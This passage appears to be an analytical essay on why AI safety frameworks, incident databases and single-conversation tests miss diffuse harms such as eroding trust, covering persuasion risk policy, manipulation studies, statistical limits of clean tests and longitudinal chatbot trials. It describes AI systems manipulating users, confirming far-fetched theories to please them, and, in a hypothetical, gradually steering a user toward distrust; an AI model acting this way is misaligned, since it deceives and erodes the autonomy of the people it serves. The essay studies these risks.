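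In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new framework as a whole.

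There is a reasonable case for the change. A policy that can block a release needs a test with a clear pass mark, and a persuasion score doesn't predict how many people a model will reach. But the criteria exclude most diffuse harms almost by definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distrust lowers vaccination by 10 percentage points among 50 million older people, and that the vaccine would have saved one in 2,000 of those who now refuse it. The number of extra deaths is

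50,000,000 × 0.10 / 2,000 = 2,500

which is enough to count as severe. But the deaths would be spread over many months and hospitals, and nobody could tell which of them were due to AI. No test before release could have predicted them either, so the risk would fail the requirement that it be measurable.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The concern this time is cyberattacks, for which a model called Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold. In September, OpenAI, still using the existing framework, announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards under the headings of containment, alignment, monitoring and misuse.

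Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It also tests for this with people, and in a study it published in March 2026, more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about health, finance or public policy. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when told to manipulate them, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative sentences in a model's output would therefore be a poor way to measure its effect on people.

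The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these developers in August 2026. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation for European regulators, even though its own framework leaves that risk out. Developers have a lot of freedom in how they test for it.

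Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list "impacts to societal trust or democratic processes" among the factors that could make a harm significant, severe or catastrophic in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. They also advise developers to track important risks that nobody can measure yet, whereas under OpenAI's framework a risk must be measurable to be tracked. The Berkeley approach is better for diffuse harm, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper, because a developer could write a paragraph about trust and call that tracking without changing anything.

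More tests for manipulation would still miss the harm in the bribe example, because they measure whether a model can change what someone believes or does. The viewer in that example believed nothing false and stopped acting on genuine videos only because forgeries had become common. A model that persuaded no participants in a test could still contribute to that result by making forgery easier.

### Why incident databases miss diffuse harm

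Once a model is in use, people can record the harm it does. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the MIT AI Incident Tracker contained 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors, the largest group, and 196 involved misinformation. The tracker rates each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm and harm to democracy, but does not rate loss of trust.

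Adding an eleventh rating for trust would help only a little, because each row describes one incident and a diffuse harm has no single incident to record. The fields cover the incident's source, the company that allegedly deployed the system, and the people it allegedly harmed. A case where a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made doesn't fit well either, since no AI system malfunctioned and perhaps none was involved.

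The number of incidents in a database also depends on how many are reported. Suppose journalists cover 10% of 2,000 harmful incidents one year and 4% of 5,000 the next. The database gains 200 entries each year, although the number of incidents has more than doubled.

Legal duties to report incidents have a similar limit. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model made people less willing to believe election officials, its developer would usually not have to report it.

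### What can a test with no failures prove?

A clean test result is informative, within limits that statisticians can calculate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that still allows for nearly 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

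The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 questions, they may be worth little more than 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. The test must also recognise a failure when one occurs. If it catches only a share s of failures, the limit becomes

3 / (n × s)

With 3,000 trials and a test that catches a tenth of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. If the test cannot catch any failures, the result sets no upper limit on that rate, however many trials the tester runs.

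Tests of single conversations may be close to that last case when the harm is diffuse. Suppose that every conversation with a chatbot makes a user 0.1 points less willing to believe official sources, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a test counts anything under 5 points as a pass. All 3,000 conversations pass. But if 99% of the accumulated loss survives until the next conversation, the total approaches

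0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points

which is twice what the test would allow. There is no evidence that chatbots have this effect. The example only shows that a perfect score on such a test would tell us nothing about whether they do.

### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a trajectory, meaning the whole history of someone's use of AI, including the order of the exchanges, the system's memory and how the person changes. Li and colleagues think safety work underestimates these harms because it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

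In one hypothetical case, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. Over several weeks, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it harder to consider other explanations.

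Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, they leave little to inspect, since investigators can copy a dangerous answer but not a gradual change in someone's confidence. Second, their causes are hard to separate. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a time period before they can measure anything, and an average may hide the people who were harmed.

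Research on social media suggests mechanisms to look for in chatbots. Li and colleagues cite work in which people who got approval for expressing moral outrage online later expressed more of it. They hypothesize that chatbots could create a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds, because a chatbot can write a new answer to fit a person's latest objection, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. They also stress that a change in users isn't harmful in itself, and cite studies in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

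Finding no unacceptable answer in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use, because some harms may appear only after prolonged use. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that examine isolated responses, since they can't show how a user's state of mind deteriorates during a conversation.

The larger claim is weaker because showing that people underestimate a harm requires some idea of its true size, and Li and colleagues have no new data on that. Social media is also a mixed precedent. Long experiments on Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign found little effect on perceived legitimacy, and researchers still disagree about whether effects build up over years. Most of the paper's examples also concern individual users, and a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot may trust election officials as much as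 before.

### Following users for longer

Testing for such effects requires following the same people over time. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

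That last result doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm, because participants decided for themselves how long to use it and lonely people may have used it more. There was also no group without a chatbot. The randomised comparisons are sounder but fairly blunt. With 327 people for each of the three formats, the minimum detectable effect between any two of them is about

2.8 × √(2 / 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

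or somewhat less after adjusting for people's answers at the start. The loss of trust in the German picture quiz was less than a quarter of that.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial that came closer to measuring trust. It asked 2,302 people to talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, some about a personal problem and others about their hobbies. Three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, though their well-being showed no lasting improvement over the hobby group's. Following advice is a more direct sign of trust than a questionnaire answer, but the trial relied on people's own reports of what they did, and it measured only their trust in the chatbot. Nobody has run a trial of similar length to test whether using chatbots changes how far people rely on newspapers, courts or election offices.

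Real conversations offer far larger samples. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated classifier to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, push them towards judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude emphatically confirmed a far-fetched theory. Milder cases were much more common.

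Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others, so if a developer uses satisfaction as an outcome measure, its scores could rise as the conversations get worse.

Rates this low are sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 65% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The researchers compared its results with human judgements, but by the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The study mostly measured the effects a conversation could have on someone. The researchers couldn't follow people after they closed the chat, so the study can't show how many ended up with false beliefs or whether the effects accumulated.

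### Indicators of human influence

Other proposals would measure how much influence people have over their society, rather than studying individual users. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, suggest tracking AI's share of the economy. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather such indicators for the economy, culture and the state.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, criticises many such proposals in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* because they don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, the share of a company's code written by AI could be 100% whether its programmers have lost control of their product or are building things they could never have built alone.

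Krueger suggests interviewing users, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. The best suggestion is to test whether the people who are supposed to supervise an AI system actually do. Suppose two benefits offices let AI draft 90% of their decisions. An inspector slips 60 drafts with serious errors into each office's queue. Staff in the first office catch 57 of them, and staff in the second catch 12. Both offices have the same adoption rate, but staff in the second mostly approve whatever the AI writes.

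This test measures trust and trustworthiness together, because the inspector knows which drafts deserve approval. It can also mislead because, according to a comment on Krueger's post, it will tend to include the kinds of error people already expect and will miss failures caused by an institution's incentives, such as when staff notice a problem but don't act on it for fear of liability.

The test also measures excessive trust in AI rather than the loss of trust in genuine evidence and sound institutions. To measure that loss, an election office could send voters a mixture of genuine notices and harmless fakes, then count how many genuine ones they reject. If that number rose over several years while voters got no better at spotting the fakes, it would be good evidence of a harmful loss of trust, though not of its cause.

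### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes in its discussion of AI agents that some problems appear only after release. Governments therefore face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

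Diffuse harm makes the dilemma worse because evidence of it takes a long time to gather. The first estimate of how the Tuskegee scandal affected Black men's health came 44 years after the news broke. A government that had waited for that estimate before acting would have missed the years when restoring trust could have done the most good.

The case against acting too early is also strong, because several obvious remedies can reduce trust. General warnings about deepfakes led people to doubt genuine videos, and labels made them trust accurate articles less. A strict limit on persuasive chatbots could block the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories. If part of the distrust is justified, a campaign to restore trust would encourage people to rely on sources that don't deserve it. A government with the power to suppress whatever it thinks damages trust in institutions could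 use that power against its critics.

How much delay costs, and whether anyone learns anything in the meantime, matters more than a general preference for caution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a harm is real, and that a measure costing 3 units would prevent 30 units of damage if it is. Acting now gains, on average,

0.2 × 30 − 3 = 3

Now suppose the government could instead wait two years, find out for certain whether the harm is real, and act only if it is. If the measure could still prevent 27 units of damage, waiting would gain

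0.2 × (27 − 3) = 4.8

and would be the better choice. If the delay cut the preventable damage to 15 units, waiting would gain only 2.4, and the government should act now.

Two years is optimistic, since in the earlier example with annual surveys, detecting a decline of one point a year took seven years when ordinary events also moved trust. Waiting also helps only if someone collects the evidence. If the government knows no more after two years than it did before, it faces the same gamble with less to gain, at 0.2 × 27 − 3 = 2.4.

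*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that requiring a very high standard of evidence for regulation leads to neglect of some risks, and proposes that early policy should aim to produce evidence. For example, governments could require developers to give independent researchers data on how people use their models. Some data has to be collected now, because researchers in 2030 won't be able to measure how readily people believed genuine videos in 2026.
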